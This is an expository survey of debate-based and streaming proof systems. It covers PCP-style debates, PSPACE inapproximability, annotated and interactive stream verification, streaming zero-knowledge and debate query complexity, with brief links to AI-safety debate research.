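| 2 | Refuter | x1 true, x2 true |
| 3 | Prover | x1 true, x2 true, x3 false |
| 4 | Refuter | x1 true, x2 false |
| 5 | Prover | x1 true, x2 true, x3 false; and x1 true, x2 false, x3 true |

In round 4, the refuter changes its choice for x2. The prover answers the new line of play and keeps the old one. An honest player's messages only grow, because its answer to a given situation never changes. The refuter's messages cannot grow this way, because no message may contain two answers by its writer to the same situation. A player that keeps changing its answers therefore leaves many earlier messages that contradict its last message. If a player misquotes the opponent's earlier moves, the opponent ignores that line.

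After the debate, the verifier proceeds as follows:

1. It reads each player's last message. A player loses if its message contains two answers to the same situation or leaves a line unanswered.
2. Otherwise, the two messages share exactly one line of play. If that line sets every variable, the verifier evaluates the formula and decides accordingly.
3. If the line is incomplete, one of the players has been stalling. The verifier picks one of the prover's earlier messages at random and also reads the refuter's message just before it. A player loses if its message breaks the rules in step 1 or is not contained in its last message.
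4. If both messages pass, the verifier finds the longest line they share. If it ends with a choice by the refuter, the prover has answered the refuter's latest move, and the verifier accepts. If it ends with a choice by the prover, the prover has ignored the refuter's reply, and the verifier rejects.

If the claim is true, an honest prover passes every check. If it is false and the refuter is honest, the prover can still pass in some rounds, but only by extending the line that the two final messages will share. With n variables, the prover can do this at most n − 1 times without completing the line and losing. For 1,000 variables and 20,003 rounds, the verifier chooses among 10,000 of the prover's messages, and at most 999 of them make the verifier accept. The probability of accepting a false claim is therefore below 10%.

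### An opponent who won't write in the code

The verifier now reads at most four messages, but each can contain up to 20,000 lines of 1,000 bits. The second step reduces the amount the verifier reads to a constant number of bits.

The players write the same messages as before, but in the code. The prover then adds a final message that contains, for each possible sequence of coin tosses, a proof that the original verifier would accept the debate with those tosses. With 20 coins, there are about a million proofs. The new verifier picks one at random and checks it by reading a few bits of the proof and of the messages it concerns.

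The prover gains nothing by encoding its own messages incorrectly, because its proofs would then fail. The refuter, however, has a reason to write messages that are not in the code, because an honest prover cannot prove anything about them and the verifier would then reject a true claim.

To prevent this, Condon and colleagues have the prover quote the refuter. The prover's final message contains:

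- an encoded copy of each of the refuter's messages, exactly as the refuter wrote it
- for each bit of these messages, a short proof that the copy has the same bit in that position
- for each sequence of coin tosses, a proof that either the original verifier accepts the decoded debate, or at least one of the refuter's messages that it reads is far from every codeword

The last kind of proof now concerns only strings that the prover has encoded itself. Such a proof exists because a polynomial-time algorithm can correct a message with up to 1/12 of its bits wrong, and can therefore also recognise a message too corrupt to correct. If the refuter writes such a message, an honest prover quotes it and proves that it cannot be corrected.

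A dishonest prover might misquote a refuter who has written everything correctly. If the prover changes at most 1/12 of the bits in its copy, the copy still decodes to the same message, so the prover gains nothing. If it changes more, the verifier can catch it by picking a random position and checking the proof that the copy matches the original there. The verifier picks a changed bit with probability at least 1/12, and the false proof then fails with probability at least 1/2, so the verifier catches the prover with probability at least 1/24.

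If the claim is false, the original verifier rejects for at least half of the coin sequences. The new verifier therefore rejects with probability at least 1/48. Repeating the check 33 times with fresh coins raises the probability of rejection above ½, and the verifier still reads only a constant number of bits.

### Why the verifier can decide no more than PSPACE

A verifier that flips O(log n) coins has only polynomially many possible coin sequences, so a deterministic polynomial-time verifier that reads the whole transcript can try them all and accept if the original verifier accepts on more than half. The result is an ordinary complete-information debate with a polynomial-time verifier, and such debates decide only languages in PSPACE. The argument works no matter how many bits the original verifier reads.

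Condon and colleagues also describe a verifier that never names the wrong winner if the player with the true claim plays well, although it may output "don't know". PSPACE contains the complement of each of its languages, so the players can hold one debate about whether the answer is yes and another, with their roles swapped, about whether it is no. The verifier in each debate never rejects a true claim that its prover defends well, so if one claim is rejected, the verifier can declare the other true. One of the two claims is false, so the verifier reaches a decision with probability at least ½.

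### From checks to clauses

These debates can also be used to show that some quantities in PSPACE are as hard to approximate as to compute exactly. One example comes from a version of the formula game with three entries in each bracket, or clause. The prover tries to make as many clauses true as possible, and the refuter tries to keep that number low. The task is to find how many true clauses the prover can guarantee.

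We reduce a language in PSPACE to this problem by introducing a variable for each bit of the transcript. The prover sets the variables for its own bits, and the refuter sets the others. Each coin sequence contributes clauses that are all true exactly when the verifier would accept.

Suppose that for some coin sequence, the verifier rejects if bits 5, 9, 20 and 31 are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The clause

(not b5 or b9 or not b20 or not b31)

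is false for exactly that pattern. To limit each clause to three entries, we split it using a new variable y:

(not b5 or b9 or y) and (not y or not b20 or not b31).

The prover sets y after the debate. It can make both clauses true exactly if the longer clause is true.

For each sequence of coin flips, a verifier that reads 10 bits can reject at most 1,024 patterns. Each rejected pattern gives a clause with 10 literals, which can be split into eight clauses of three literals, so each sequence contributes at most 8,192 short clauses. We can add clauses that are always true to make the number the same for every sequence.

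On a yes-instance, the prover can make every clause true. On a no-instance, the refuter can make the verifier reject for at least half of the coin sequences, and each of those sequences has at least one false clause, so at least one clause in 16,384 is false. A polynomial-time algorithm that approximated the number of true clauses closely enough to detect this gap could decide every language in PSPACE, so such an algorithm exists only if P = PSPACE. The argument works only if the verifier reads a constant number of bits, because otherwise the gap would shrink as the input grew.

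A rougher approximation is easy if every clause contains at least one of the prover's variables. A polynomial-time algorithm can delete the refuter's variables and use Johnson's 1974 method to make at least half of the shortened clauses true. These clauses stay true whatever the refuter does, so the algorithm achieves at least half of the number of true clauses that the prover can guarantee. Condon and colleagues prove that even for these formulas, approximating this number within some constant factor closer to 1 is PSPACE-hard. Bodlaender later showed that a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve some constant factor for all formulas with three entries per clause.

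### Automata and a word game

For other problems, even an answer that is wrong by a factor of n^c, for some constant c > 0, is PSPACE-hard to find.

One of these problems is to find a string that as many of the given finite automata as possible accept. The problem has no opponent, but a single string, which may be exponentially long, can list the prover's replies to every possible sequence of choices by the refuter. Each automaton checks one clause and the parts of the list that affect it.

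Another is generalised geography, a version of the game in which players take turns naming countries, each starting with the last letter of the one before. The players move a marker along the edges of a directed graph and may use each edge only once. The first player wants the game to last as long as possible.

Condon and colleagues build a graph in which the players' early moves set the variables of a formula. The first player then names clauses it claims are true. If the second player accepts a claim, the game continues for n² more moves. If the second player challenges a false clause, the game soon ends, but challenging a true one leads to a path with n⁴ vertices. With n variables and k true clauses, the game lasts about 4n + kn² moves. For n = 100 and k = 250, that is about 2.5 million moves, nearly all of them due to true clauses. A good estimate of the game's length therefore gives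 a good estimate of k. This graph gives a constant inapproximability factor, and replacing the clauses with larger formulas raises it to n^c. Bodlaender later found a simpler proof for this game that does not use debates.

### A refuter who tosses coins

In the debates so far, the refuter has to find the flaw in the prover's argument. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues show in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, first presented in 1994, that the refuter can write random bits instead. The verifier still flips only O(log n) coins and reads only a constant number of bits of the transcript, and it can still decide exactly the languages in PSPACE.

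Shamir's theorem provides such a debate for a verifier that reads everything. As in the layered circuit protocol, random messages turn a claim about one polynomial into claims about the next, until they reach a polynomial that the verifier can compute itself. But a dishonest prover has to cheat at only one step, so a verifier that read only a few messages would probably miss the cheating.

Condon and colleagues force a cheating prover to cheat in most of the steps. Each of the prover's messages repeats all its earlier claims about the m polynomials. The next random message combines the claims about each polynomial into one, which leads to two new claims about the following polynomial. The prover adds these to its list.

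On a no-instance, the claim about the first polynomial is false. Each time the prover sends a message that follows the rules, the list very probably gains a false claim about the next polynomial, and that claim stays on the list. After m such messages, the list almost certainly contains a false claim about the last polynomial, which the verifier can detect. The prover writes 2m messages after its first, so to avoid detection it must break the rules in more than half of them.

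The prover's last message also contains a copy of every random message. The verifier reads it, picks an earlier message at random and checks that this message follows from the one before. It also compares one bit of the relevant random message with the copy. If the prover cheats, the verifier has a probability of at least 1/2 of picking a message that breaks the rules, and then a probability of at least 1/3 of detecting the violation. It therefore catches a cheating prover with probability at least 1/6.

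The prover then encodes its messages as before, so that the verifier reads only a constant number of bits. The refuter doesn't need to encode its messages, because the verifier reads only a few of their bits.

### Problems with chance in them

The random refuter makes it possible to prove similar results about games against nature and other problems that involve chance. The following quantities are PSPACE-hard to approximate within the factors shown, where n measures the size of the problem:

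| Problem | Quantity | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Formula game with random moves by the refuter | Expected number of true clauses | Some constant |
| Geography against a random opponent | Expected number of moves | n^c for every c < ½ |
| Solitaire Mah-Jongg with unlimited tiles | Best chance of winning | n^c for some c > 0 |
| Crossing a network whose links fail at random | Best chance of reaching the target | 2^(n^c) for some c > 0 |

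In solitaire Mah-Jongg, the player removes matching pairs of tiles, some of which hide others. Condon and colleagues construct an arrangement in which the player's early choices set the prover's variables and hidden tiles set the random ones. Each true clause lets the player uncover more hidden tiles. To win, the player must find a complete set of key tiles among them, so the chance of winning depends strongly on the number of true clauses.

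In the network problem, links can fail after every step, with probabilities that depend on the traveller's position. The basic construction gives two cases in which the traveller's chances of success differ by a constant factor. Joining copies of the network in series and in parallel widens the gap. For example, if the chances are 0.6 and 0.5, a traveller who must cross 100 copies in series is about 83 million times as likely to succeed in the first case as in the second.

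Shamir's theorem is enough to show that some other quantities are hard to approximate, such as the prover's best chance of making every clause true in a game against an opponent who moves at random. It is PSPACE-hard to approximate this chance within a factor of 2^(n^c) for some c > 0.

### Shorter transcripts

These debates can be much longer than the ones they replace, partly because the players repeat all earlier moves in each message. According to Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, the original approach seems to make the approximation problem at least cubically larger than the exact one, even with the most efficient proofs then available. Drucker shortens the debates. If a circuit with s gates can judge the ordinary debate, the new transcript has s bits, up to a factor that is a power of log s, and the verifier tosses log₂ s coins plus a constant multiple of log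 log s.

The difference affects how hard approximation must be. Suppose the exact version of the formula game takes 2^n steps. With a cubic increase in size, it follows only that approximation takes about 2^(n^(1/3)) steps. Drucker's construction raises this lower bound to 2^(n/(log n)^c) for some constant c.

The number of coins is close to the minimum. A verifier with r coins can read at most a constant times 2^r positions of the transcript, so an algorithm can ignore the rest and solve the remaining game by brute force. If 0.9 · log₂ n coins were enough for a formula of length n, the verifier could read only about n^0.9 positions. The algorithm would then solve the game in about 2^(C · n^0.9) steps for some constant C, which would be a major breakthrough.

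Drucker has the players use a code for conversations over a noisy line so that they don't have to repeat earlier moves. Braverman and Rao developed this code from earlier work by Schulman. It lets both sides recover the whole exchange even if almost a quarter of the symbols arrive wrong. On a no-instance, the refuter can therefore keep the transcript far from every transcript that the ordinary verifier would accept. The prover ends the debate with a proof that the transcript is acceptable, and the verifier detects a false proof by reading a constant number of bits.

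A player might again refuse to use the code. Checking directly whether a player has used it is difficult because nobody knows how to carry out the code in polynomial time. The players therefore hold a second debate, with a constant number of turns, about whether one of them has followed the code. The other player has no incentive to depart from the code. Drucker leaves open whether debates with a random refuter can be as short, since a player who only tosses coins cannot follow the code.

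## Verifiers that see the data only once

Every verifier so far could reread its input. Suppose the input is a stream, such as all of a shop's sales, and the verifier sees each item only once. The verifier keeps a small summary, while the prover stores everything. Afterwards the verifier must find out, for example, how many pairs of jeans the shop sold, without trusting the prover.

Reading the input once is different from reading a proof or debate once. In *Quantum Logspace Computations are Verifiable* (2023), for example, the verifier reads the proof once but can reread the input any number of times.

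Many exact questions about a stream take a lot of memory to answer without a prover. Suppose the items come from a universe of n possible items, and item i appears f_i times. The sum of squares, f_1² + f_2² + … + f_n², measures how unevenly the stream is spread over the items. For example, four different items give 4, and four copies of the same item give 16. A machine that reads the stream once without a prover's help needs memory proportional to n to compute this sum exactly, even if it can toss coins.

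### Annotated data streams

In *Annotations in Data Streams*, Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues (2012) let the prover add notes to the stream, but the verifier sends nothing back. They call the protocol an (h, v)-scheme if the notes take O(h) bits in total and the verifier has O(v) bits of memory. The verifier either gives an answer or refuses to. It errs with probability at most 1/3, and a refusal counts as an error only if the prover is honest.

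The resources a scheme needs can depend on whether the prover knows the rest of the stream in advance. A prover that knows a whole list of numbers can announce the median at the start. The verifier then counts the smaller and larger numbers as they pass, which takes only logarithmic memory. An online prover knows only the items that have already passed, so it learns the median too late for the verifier to count. In the schemes below, the prover is online and writes its notes at the end of the stream.

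The simplest example is the index problem, in which the verifier sees a long string of bits, then a position, and must name the bit at that position. Suppose the verifier divides a string of a million bits into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 bits. For each block, it stores a fingerprint of the positions that hold a 1, using the same kind of fingerprint as the protocols with hidden coins. Once the position arrives, the prover repeats the whole block containing it, and the verifier checks that block's fingerprint against the stored one. With a prime just above 100,000, a false block passes with probability at most 1%. The prover sends 1,000 bits, and the verifier stores 17,000 bits of fingerprints instead of the million-bit string.

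### The sum of squares on a grid

The sum of squares depends on every item, so repeating one block is not enough. Chakrabarti and colleagues arrange the universe in a grid, and the prover sends a polynomial that summarises all the columns.

Take a universe of four items. A and B are in row 0, and C and D are in row 1. The left column contains A and C, and the right column contains B and D. If A appears a times and C appears c times, the polynomial

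a(1 − x) + cx

equals a in row 0 and c in row 1, and it also has a value in rows that don't exist, such as row 7. It is the low-degree extension of the left column, constructed in the same way as the extensions of gate values in the layered circuit protocol.

Before the stream starts, the verifier secretly draws a random row r. It then keeps one total per column, the value of that column's polynomial in row r. An item from row 0 adds 1 − r to its column's total, and an item from row 1 adds r. With r = 7 and arithmetic modulo 101, these amounts are −6 and 7. The stream A, D, A, C gives:

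| Item | Added to its column | Left total | Right total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| D | 7 | −6 | 7 |
| A | −6 | −12 | 7 |
| C | 7 | −5 | 7 |

The verifier does not know how often any item appeared. The prover does, and sends the sum of the squares of the two column polynomials:

s(x) = (2 − x)² + x² = 2x² − 4x + 4.

The values s(0) = 4 and s(1) = 2 are the sums of squares for the two rows, so the answer is 4 + 2 = 6. To check the polynomial, the verifier computes s(7) = 74 and compares it with the sum of the squares of its own totals, (−5)² + 7² = 74.

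A prover who wants the answer to be 7 could send 2x² − 3x + 4, whose values at 0 and 1 are 4 and 3. At r = 7 it gives 81, so the verifier refuses to answer. The verifier would have accepted this polynomial only if r had been 0. It accepts a false polynomial of degree 2 with probability at most 2/101.

With more rows, an item adds the value at r of the polynomial that equals 1 in the item's row and 0 in the others. The verifier still changes only one total per item, and it can delete an item by subtracting the same amount. With h rows and v columns, the verifier keeps v totals, and the prover sends a polynomial of degree 2(h − 1).

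A universe of 2^20 items, about a million, fits in a grid of 1,024 by 1,024. The verifier stores 1,024 totals and r, and the prover sends 2,047 coefficients. A 61-bit prime is large enough for a stream of up to a billion items, so the verifier needs about 8 kilobytes of memory and the message is about 16 kilobytes. The verifier accepts a false answer with probability below one in a quadrillion. Changing the grid's shape trades the verifier's memory against the length of the prover's message. With 16 columns and 65,536 rows, the verifier needs only 16 totals, but the prover must send 131,071 coefficients.

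The method also works for higher powers of the frequencies, but the polynomial is longer. Counting the distinct items is harder because it requires a function that is 0 at frequency 0 and 1 at every other frequency, and a polynomial with these values has a very high degree if some items are frequent. Ghosh (2020), in *New Verification Schemes for Frequency-Based Functions on Data Streams*, gives a scheme for the sum of any function of the frequencies, in which the proof length and the verifier's memory are each at most about n^(2/3) · log n bits. For n = 2^20, n^(2/3) is about 10,000, while the square root of n is 1,024.

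### Why a single message cannot do much better

Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that in any online scheme for the index problem, h · v must be at least proportional to the length of the string. Their proof removes the prover and shows what the verifier would need to replace it:

1. While the string passes, run a number of independent copies of the verifier proportional to h, each with its own coins. This takes memory proportional to h · v.
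2. When the position arrives, try all 2^h messages that the prover could have sent.
3. Answer 1 if some message would make most of the copies answer 1, and otherwise answer 0.

If the correct bit is 1, the honest prover's message very probably convinces most of the copies. If it is 0, any particular message misleads a single copy with probability at most 1/3, and with enough copies it misleads most of them with probability at most (1/3)·2^−h. For h = 10, each of the 1,024 messages has a chance of at most 1 in 3,072 of misleading most of the copies, so the chance that any of them does is at most 1/3.

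The verifier can therefore solve the index problem alone with memory proportional to h · v. But a summary that lets one recover any bit of a string must be about as long as the string. Trying all the messages takes exponential time, but the argument concerns only memory.

The same limit applies to the sum of squares, even if the prover knows the stream in advance. Suppose the stream lists the members of one set and then those of another. An item in only one set contributes 1 to the sum and an item in both contributes 4, so the sum exceeds the length of the stream exactly when the sets overlap. Chakrabarti and colleagues, generalising a result by Klauck, show that checking that two sets are disjoint requires h · v to be at least proportional to n. The grid scheme is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors.

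These limits are less informative when the stream is much shorter than the universe, as with a few thousand of 2^128 possible addresses. *Annotations for Sparse Data Streams* (2013) gives schemes in which the notes and the verifier's memory both grow more slowly than the number of items in the stream. For some other problems, the notes don't help at all. *Semi-Streaming Algorithms for Annotated Graph Streams* (Thaler, 2014) shows that, for one way of presenting a graph's edges, deciding whether the graph is connected is as hard with a prover's notes as without them.

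### Twenty short rounds

Interaction can avoid the trade-off. In *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs*, Cormode, Thaler and Yi (2011) let the verifier and the prover exchange messages after the stream has passed. They measure a protocol by its number of rounds, the verifier's memory and the total length of the messages. An honest prover must always convince the verifier.

Their protocol for the sum of squares replaces the grid's 1,024 rows and columns with 20 dimensions of length 2, so each of the 2^20 items has a 20-bit label. The verifier draws a secret point with coordinates r_1, …, r_20 and keeps a single total. Each item adds to it a product of 20 factors, one for each bit of the item's label. The factor for bit k is r_k if the bit is 1 and 1 − r_k if it is 0.

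In the small example, each label has two bits, one for the row and one for the column. With the secret point (7, 4), each A adds (1 − 7)(1 − 4) = 18, each D adds 7 · 4 = 28, and each C adds 7 · (1 − 4) = −21. The stream A, D, A, C totals 18 + 28 + 18 − 21 = 43.

The sum-check protocol then proves the answer:

1. The prover sends 2x² − 4x + 4, as before. The verifier finds that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, reveals its first coordinate, 7, and gets the value 74.
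2. The prover fixes the row at 7 and sends the square of the extension as a polynomial in the column y, which is (12y − 5)². Its values at 0 and 1 are 25 and 49, which add up to 74.
3. The verifier evaluates this polynomial at its second coordinate, 4, and gets 43². This matches the square of its own total.

The verifier squares its total only at the end because it could not update a total based on squared frequencies. When an item appears for the (f + 1)-th time, its squared frequency grows by 2f + 1, and the verifier does not know f.

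With 2^20 items, the protocol takes 20 rounds, and each of the prover's polynomials has three coefficients. The following table counts how many numbers each method needs, including the secret point and the current polynomial:

| Method | Numbers in memory | Numbers sent |
|---|---|---|
| Counting every item without a prover | 1,048,576 | 0 |
| One message | 1,025 | 2,047 |
| 20 rounds | 25 | 79 |

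With 61-bit numbers, the verifier in the last row needs less than 200 bytes of memory, and the messages total about 600 bytes. Memory and total message length are both proportional to log n when counted in numbers, which is O((log n)²) bits if each number has O(log n) bits.

The 20-round protocol was also much faster for the prover when Cormode and colleagues implemented both protocols. With 2^22 possible items, the prover needed 0.2 seconds for the 20-round type and several minutes for the single-message type. The verifier was somewhat slower with the 20-round type, processing about 21 million items per second instead of 35 million. In tests where they altered parts of the proof or computed it from a slightly different stream, the verifier rejected it each time.

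Cormode and colleagues also adapt the layered protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues, which covers every problem in NC. Its verifier needs the input only to evaluate the input's low-degree extension at one random point, which it can do as the stream passes. Memory and communication are polylogarithmic, meaning at most a fixed power of log n. But the adapted protocol takes many more rounds. For a terabyte of data, Cormode and colleagues estimate that it needs thousands, compared with about 40 for their own protocol.

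### Why the random point comes first and stays hidden

A verifier that can reread its input can draw each random value after receiving the polynomial it tests, then return to the input for the final check. A streaming verifier must choose its random point before the first item arrives, for the same reason that a verifier with little memory must choose its secret number before it fingerprints a list.

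The prover must not learn the point r before it sends its polynomial. Suppose it knows in the grid example that r = 7 and wants to claim 7 instead of 6. It can add 31(x − 7), which is zero at x = 7, to the true polynomial. Modulo 101, the result is 2x² + 27x + 90. Its values at 0 and 1 are 90 and 18, which add up to 7, and its value at 7 is still 74, so the verifier accepts the false answer. The prover could get any other answer accepted in the same way.

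In the 20-round protocol, the verifier therefore reveals each coordinate only after the prover has sent the polynomial that this coordinate tests. It never needs to reveal the last coordinate. Its messages are only random numbers, but it must keep them secret while the stream passes.

After one conversation, the prover knows almost the entire point, so the verifier cannot safely use it for another question. Cormode and colleagues suggest asking several questions in parallel, round by round, or keeping a separate point and total for each future question. With the second method, 100 questions about 2^20 items would require storing 2,100 numbers. *Stream Verification* (Thaler, 2015) describes protocols that use encryption to let the verifier reuse its secret randomness. These are secure only against provers that run in polynomial time, while the protocols above are secure against provers with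 unlimited computing power.

### Two or three messages

Long conversations can be slow over a network, so researchers also looked for protocols with only a few messages. The sum-check approach gives costs of about n^(1/(k+1)) with 2k − 1 messages. For 2^20 items, ignoring logarithmic factors, the cost is about 1,000 with one message, 100 with three and 32 with five. Klauck and Prakash claimed in 2013 that these costs were the best possible, even for the index problem.

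Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues (2015), in *Verifiable Stream Computation and Arthur–Merlin Communication*, found that this proof relies on an unstated assumption that the verifier's messages don't depend on the input, as was true of all earlier protocols. Without this restriction, they solve the index problem with two messages and about log n bits of memory and communication.

The idea is to draw a line through the item in question and the secret point. In the example, the stream's full low-degree extension is

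f(x, y) = 2 − x − 2y + 2xy,

and the verifier knows that its value at (7, 4) is 43. Suppose it now wants to know how often A appeared, which is f(0, 0):

1. The verifier chooses a line on which A is at t = 0 and its secret point is at a random t other than 0, say t = 2. Modulo 101, this line consists of the points (54t, 2t), because 2 · 54 leaves 7. The verifier sends the line but not the number 2.
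2. The prover sends f along the line, which is 14t² − 58t + 2.
3. The verifier evaluates this polynomial at t = 2 and gets −58, which equals 43 modulo 101. The check succeeds, so it reads off the value at t = 0. A appeared twice.

The prover knows that the secret point is on the line, but not which of 100 points it is. A false polynomial of degree 2 agrees with the true one at no more than two of these points, so the verifier catches a lie with probability at least 98%. With 20-bit labels, the verifier sends 20 numbers to describe the line's direction, and the prover replies with 21 coefficients.

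Chakrabarti and colleagues also give a two-message protocol for counting the data points in a given range, and three-message protocols for finding the median and the data point nearest to a given point. All of these protocols use memory and communication polylogarithmic in n.

Hiding the coins therefore makes an exponential difference to streaming verifiers that exchange a constant number of messages. Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion to public coins does not apply to them, because it lets the verifier talk to the prover before looking at the input. In the line protocol, the message to the prover must depend on the question without revealing which point on the line is secret.

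The sum of squares, by contrast, has no polylogarithmic three-message protocol of this type, in which the verifier's messages depend on the question but not on the earlier data. This follows from a proof by Chakrabarti and colleagues that any such protocol for checking whether two sets are disjoint has complexity at least about n^(1/3). If the messages can depend on the whole stream, nobody has proved a substantial lower bound, even for two messages.

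### Proofs that don't remind the verifier of the data

A prover may reveal more than the answer to the verifier's question. In the line protocol, a dishonest verifier could wait until the stream has ended and then choose the line through A and D, which consists of the points (t, t). The prover would reply with 2t² − 3t + 2. By evaluating this polynomial at 0 and 1, the verifier would learn that A appeared twice and D once, although it was entitled to only one of these counts.

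In *Streaming Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Cormode, Dall'Agnol and colleagues (2023) construct protocols that reveal almost nothing except the answer. The protocols protect data that the verifier has already seen but could not store, whereas standard zero-knowledge proofs usually protect information that is hard to compute.

Two techniques prevent the leak. In the first, the prover commits to its polynomial without showing it, and later reveals only the combination of its coefficients that the verifier needs for its check. The second makes the verifier show that it chose its secret point before the data arrived. Both parties first see a long random string of possible points, and the verifier remembers where its own point occurs. To switch to another point later, a dishonest verifier would have to know that point's position in the string, but it can store only a few positions.

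These protocols need no cryptographic assumptions, because a verifier with little memory cannot store the information it would need to exploit. The verifier's memory remains polylogarithmic. The random string is slightly longer than the stream, but the parties can reuse it for several conversations. Cormode and colleagues leave open whether the total communication can be shorter than the stream, and whether every streaming proof with polylogarithmic memory has a zero-knowledge version.

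Some newer work applies similar limits to other parts of a proof system. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Sublinear Space* (2025) limits the prover's memory. To prove the result of a computation with T steps, its prover makes a few passes over the data and needs memory of about √T, up to logarithmic factors. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) applies the protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues to AI safety and limits the number of questions the verifier can ask an oracle, an outside source of answers that the computation relies on.

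## How many symbols of a debate a judge must read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues study a verifier that, unlike a streaming verifier, can look up any part of the input and the debate at any time, but should read as few bits as possible. The number of bits read is meant to measure the cost of human oversight, because a judge's time is usually one of the most expensive resources in a debate.

### Debate query complexity

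Let the function f assign 0 or 1 to every n-bit input. The prover argues for 1 and the refuter for 0, and they take turns writing one bit each for a fixed number of rounds. The verifier tosses no coins. It reads one bit at a time from the input or the transcript, and what it has read so far can determine where it looks next.

The debate query complexity of f is the smallest number of bits a verifier must read, in the worst case, so that the player with the true claim can force a win. It does not include the length of the transcript, the players' effort or anything the verifier knows in advance.

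The circuit walk from the section on verifiers without coins gives a first upper bound. The players write one bit for each gate they pass, and the verifier reads these bits and the input bit where the walk ends. If the circuit has depth D, its longest path has D gates, so the verifier reads at most D + 1 bits. This bound is small for shallow circuits, but a circuit with a million gates and depth 1,000 could require 1,001 bits.

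### Pointing to one gate

Cross-examination needs far fewer bits for such a circuit:

1. The refuter writes down the value of every gate.
2. The prover names a gate whose value does not follow from the two values it reads. If the refuter has written 1 for the output gate, the prover can name that gate instead.
3. The verifier reads the gate's number, its recorded value and the two values it reads. It accepts if the gate is wrong or if it is the output gate and has the value 1. Otherwise, it rejects.

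Take the earlier six-gate circuit and the input 0110. The output is 1, so the refuter has to lie:

| Gate | Computes | True value | Refuter writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | x1 AND x2 | 0 | 0 |
| G2 | x2 AND x3 | 1 | 0 |
| G3 | x3 AND x4 | 0 | 0 |
| G4 | G1 OR G2 | 1 | 0 |
| G5 | G2 OR G3 | 1 | 0 |
| G6 | G4 AND G5 | 1 | 0 |

Four values are false, but G4, G5 and G6 follow from the other values in the record. Only G2 does not, so the prover names it. The verifier reads three bits for the gate's number and one for its recorded value, then looks up x2 and x3 in the input. Both are 1, so G2 cannot be 0, and the verifier accepts.

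If the output is 1 and the refuter writes 0, at least one gate must fail the check, though the refuter can choose where. The first gate with a false value, in the order of the computation, reads only true values, so its own value cannot follow from them. If the output is 0, an honest refuter writes the true values, and every gate passes the check.

The judge therefore needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates. This bound is six bits for the small circuit, more than the four bits of its input, but only 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) already contained a protocol of this kind, in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the verifier checks only the location that the other debater names.

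The saving is clearest for parity (whether the input contains an odd number of 1s), because changing any single bit changes the answer. A chain of 999,999 gates can compute the parity of a million bits by updating a running result with each new bit. The verifier reads 23 bits, at most two of them from the input.

The verifier could not do this with a prover alone. The prover could behave as if one input bit had the opposite value, and the verifier would notice only if it read that bit. In the single-prover proofs that *How to Avoid Debate* builds on, a verifier that reads only part of the input needs to reject an input only if it is far from every yes-instance. For parity, every input is at most one bit away from a yes-instance.

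### Why the verifier needs at least log n bits

The first position that the verifier reads is always the same. The second can depend on the first bit, so it has at most two possibilities, and the third has at most four. A verifier that reads ℓ bits therefore chooses them from at most 2^ℓ − 1 positions.

Changing an input bit outside these positions cannot change the verdict in any debate, so it cannot change which player can force a win. This means f does not depend on that bit. If f depends on all n bits, 2^ℓ − 1 must be at least n, so ℓ is greater than log n.

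For parity on a million bits, 19 queries cover only 524,287 positions, so the verifier needs at least 20. The debate query complexity is therefore between 20 and 23.

### What O(log n) bits can decide

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the functions with debate query complexity O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The suffix "/poly" means that the machine also receives an advice string of polynomial length, which can depend only on the input's length and need not be computable from it. One bit of advice for each length n could encode whether the n-th computer program halts, so PSPACE/poly contains some undecidable languages. The advice is necessary because debate query complexity allows a different verifier for each input length and does not require a general method for constructing these verifiers.

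The proof that O(log n) bits are enough for PSPACE/poly starts with an ordinary debate, in which a polynomial-time verifier reads everything. A circuit with polynomially many gates can compute that verifier's decision from the input and the transcript. After the debate, the refuter writes down the value of every gate in this circuit, and the prover names one gate. If the circuit has n³ gates, the new verifier reads 3 log n + 3 bits, or 33 for an input of 1,000 bits.

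Cross-examining the new verifier would not further reduce the number of bits read. A verifier that reads ℓ bits may need a circuit of about 2^ℓ gates, so the next round of cross-examination would again require reading about ℓ + 3 bits.

For the other direction, suppose the verifier reads a · log n bits for some constant a. There are then fewer than n^a positions it could ever read. The advice is a table of polynomial length that lists which position the verifier reads next after each sequence of bits, and which verdict it finally reaches.

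The debate may be much longer, but the players can skip every round that the verifier never reads. For each skipped round, the player with the true claim assumes that the opponent wrote 0, works out its own reply and continues from there. This player still wins because its strategy beats every opponent, including one who really wrote 0. The shortened debate has polynomial length and a polynomial-time verifier with advice, so the function is in PSPACE/poly.

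### Verifiers that toss coins

Condon and colleagues showed that a verifier with coins can decide every language in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits of the debate transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a verifier with coins must read at least log n − 3 bits to compute a function f that depends on all n input bits with error at most 1/3. For an input of a million bits, the bound is about 17 bits. The two results are compatible because the first counts only transcript bits and lets the verifier read the whole input, while the second also counts the input bits it reads.

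For each position i, the proof uses two inputs that differ only in bit i and have different answers. The refuter plays its honest strategy for the input with answer 0, and the prover plays its honest strategy for the input with answer 1. The resulting transcript is possible for both inputs, and in each case the player with the true claim has played correctly. The verifier must therefore give opposite verdicts on the same transcript, which it can do only by reading bit i.

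Suppose the verifier reads fewer than log n − 3 bits. For any fixed sequence of coin tosses, there are fewer than n/8 positions it could ever read, so more than 7/8 of the pairs contain two inputs it cannot tell apart. It is wrong about one input in each of those pairs, so its average error is above 7/16, and its error on some input is above 1/3.

This paper also defines a randomised verifier more narrowly. The verifier must agree, with probability at least 2/3, with a given deterministic verifier that reaches the right verdict. Condon and colleagues require only that the right player probably wins. The difference has little effect on the lower bound, because we can define the deterministic verdict as the one the randomised verifier reaches more than half the time.

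Letting a verifier toss coins cannot greatly reduce the number of bits it must read. If a randomised verifier reads q bits of a k-round debate about an n-bit input, a deterministic verifier can manage with fewer than q + log(2k + n) + 10. It uses the majority of the randomised verifier's decisions over many fixed sequences of coin tosses, and the players cross-examine the circuit that computes this majority. For q = 30, a million rounds and a million-bit input, the deterministic verifier needs about 62 bits.

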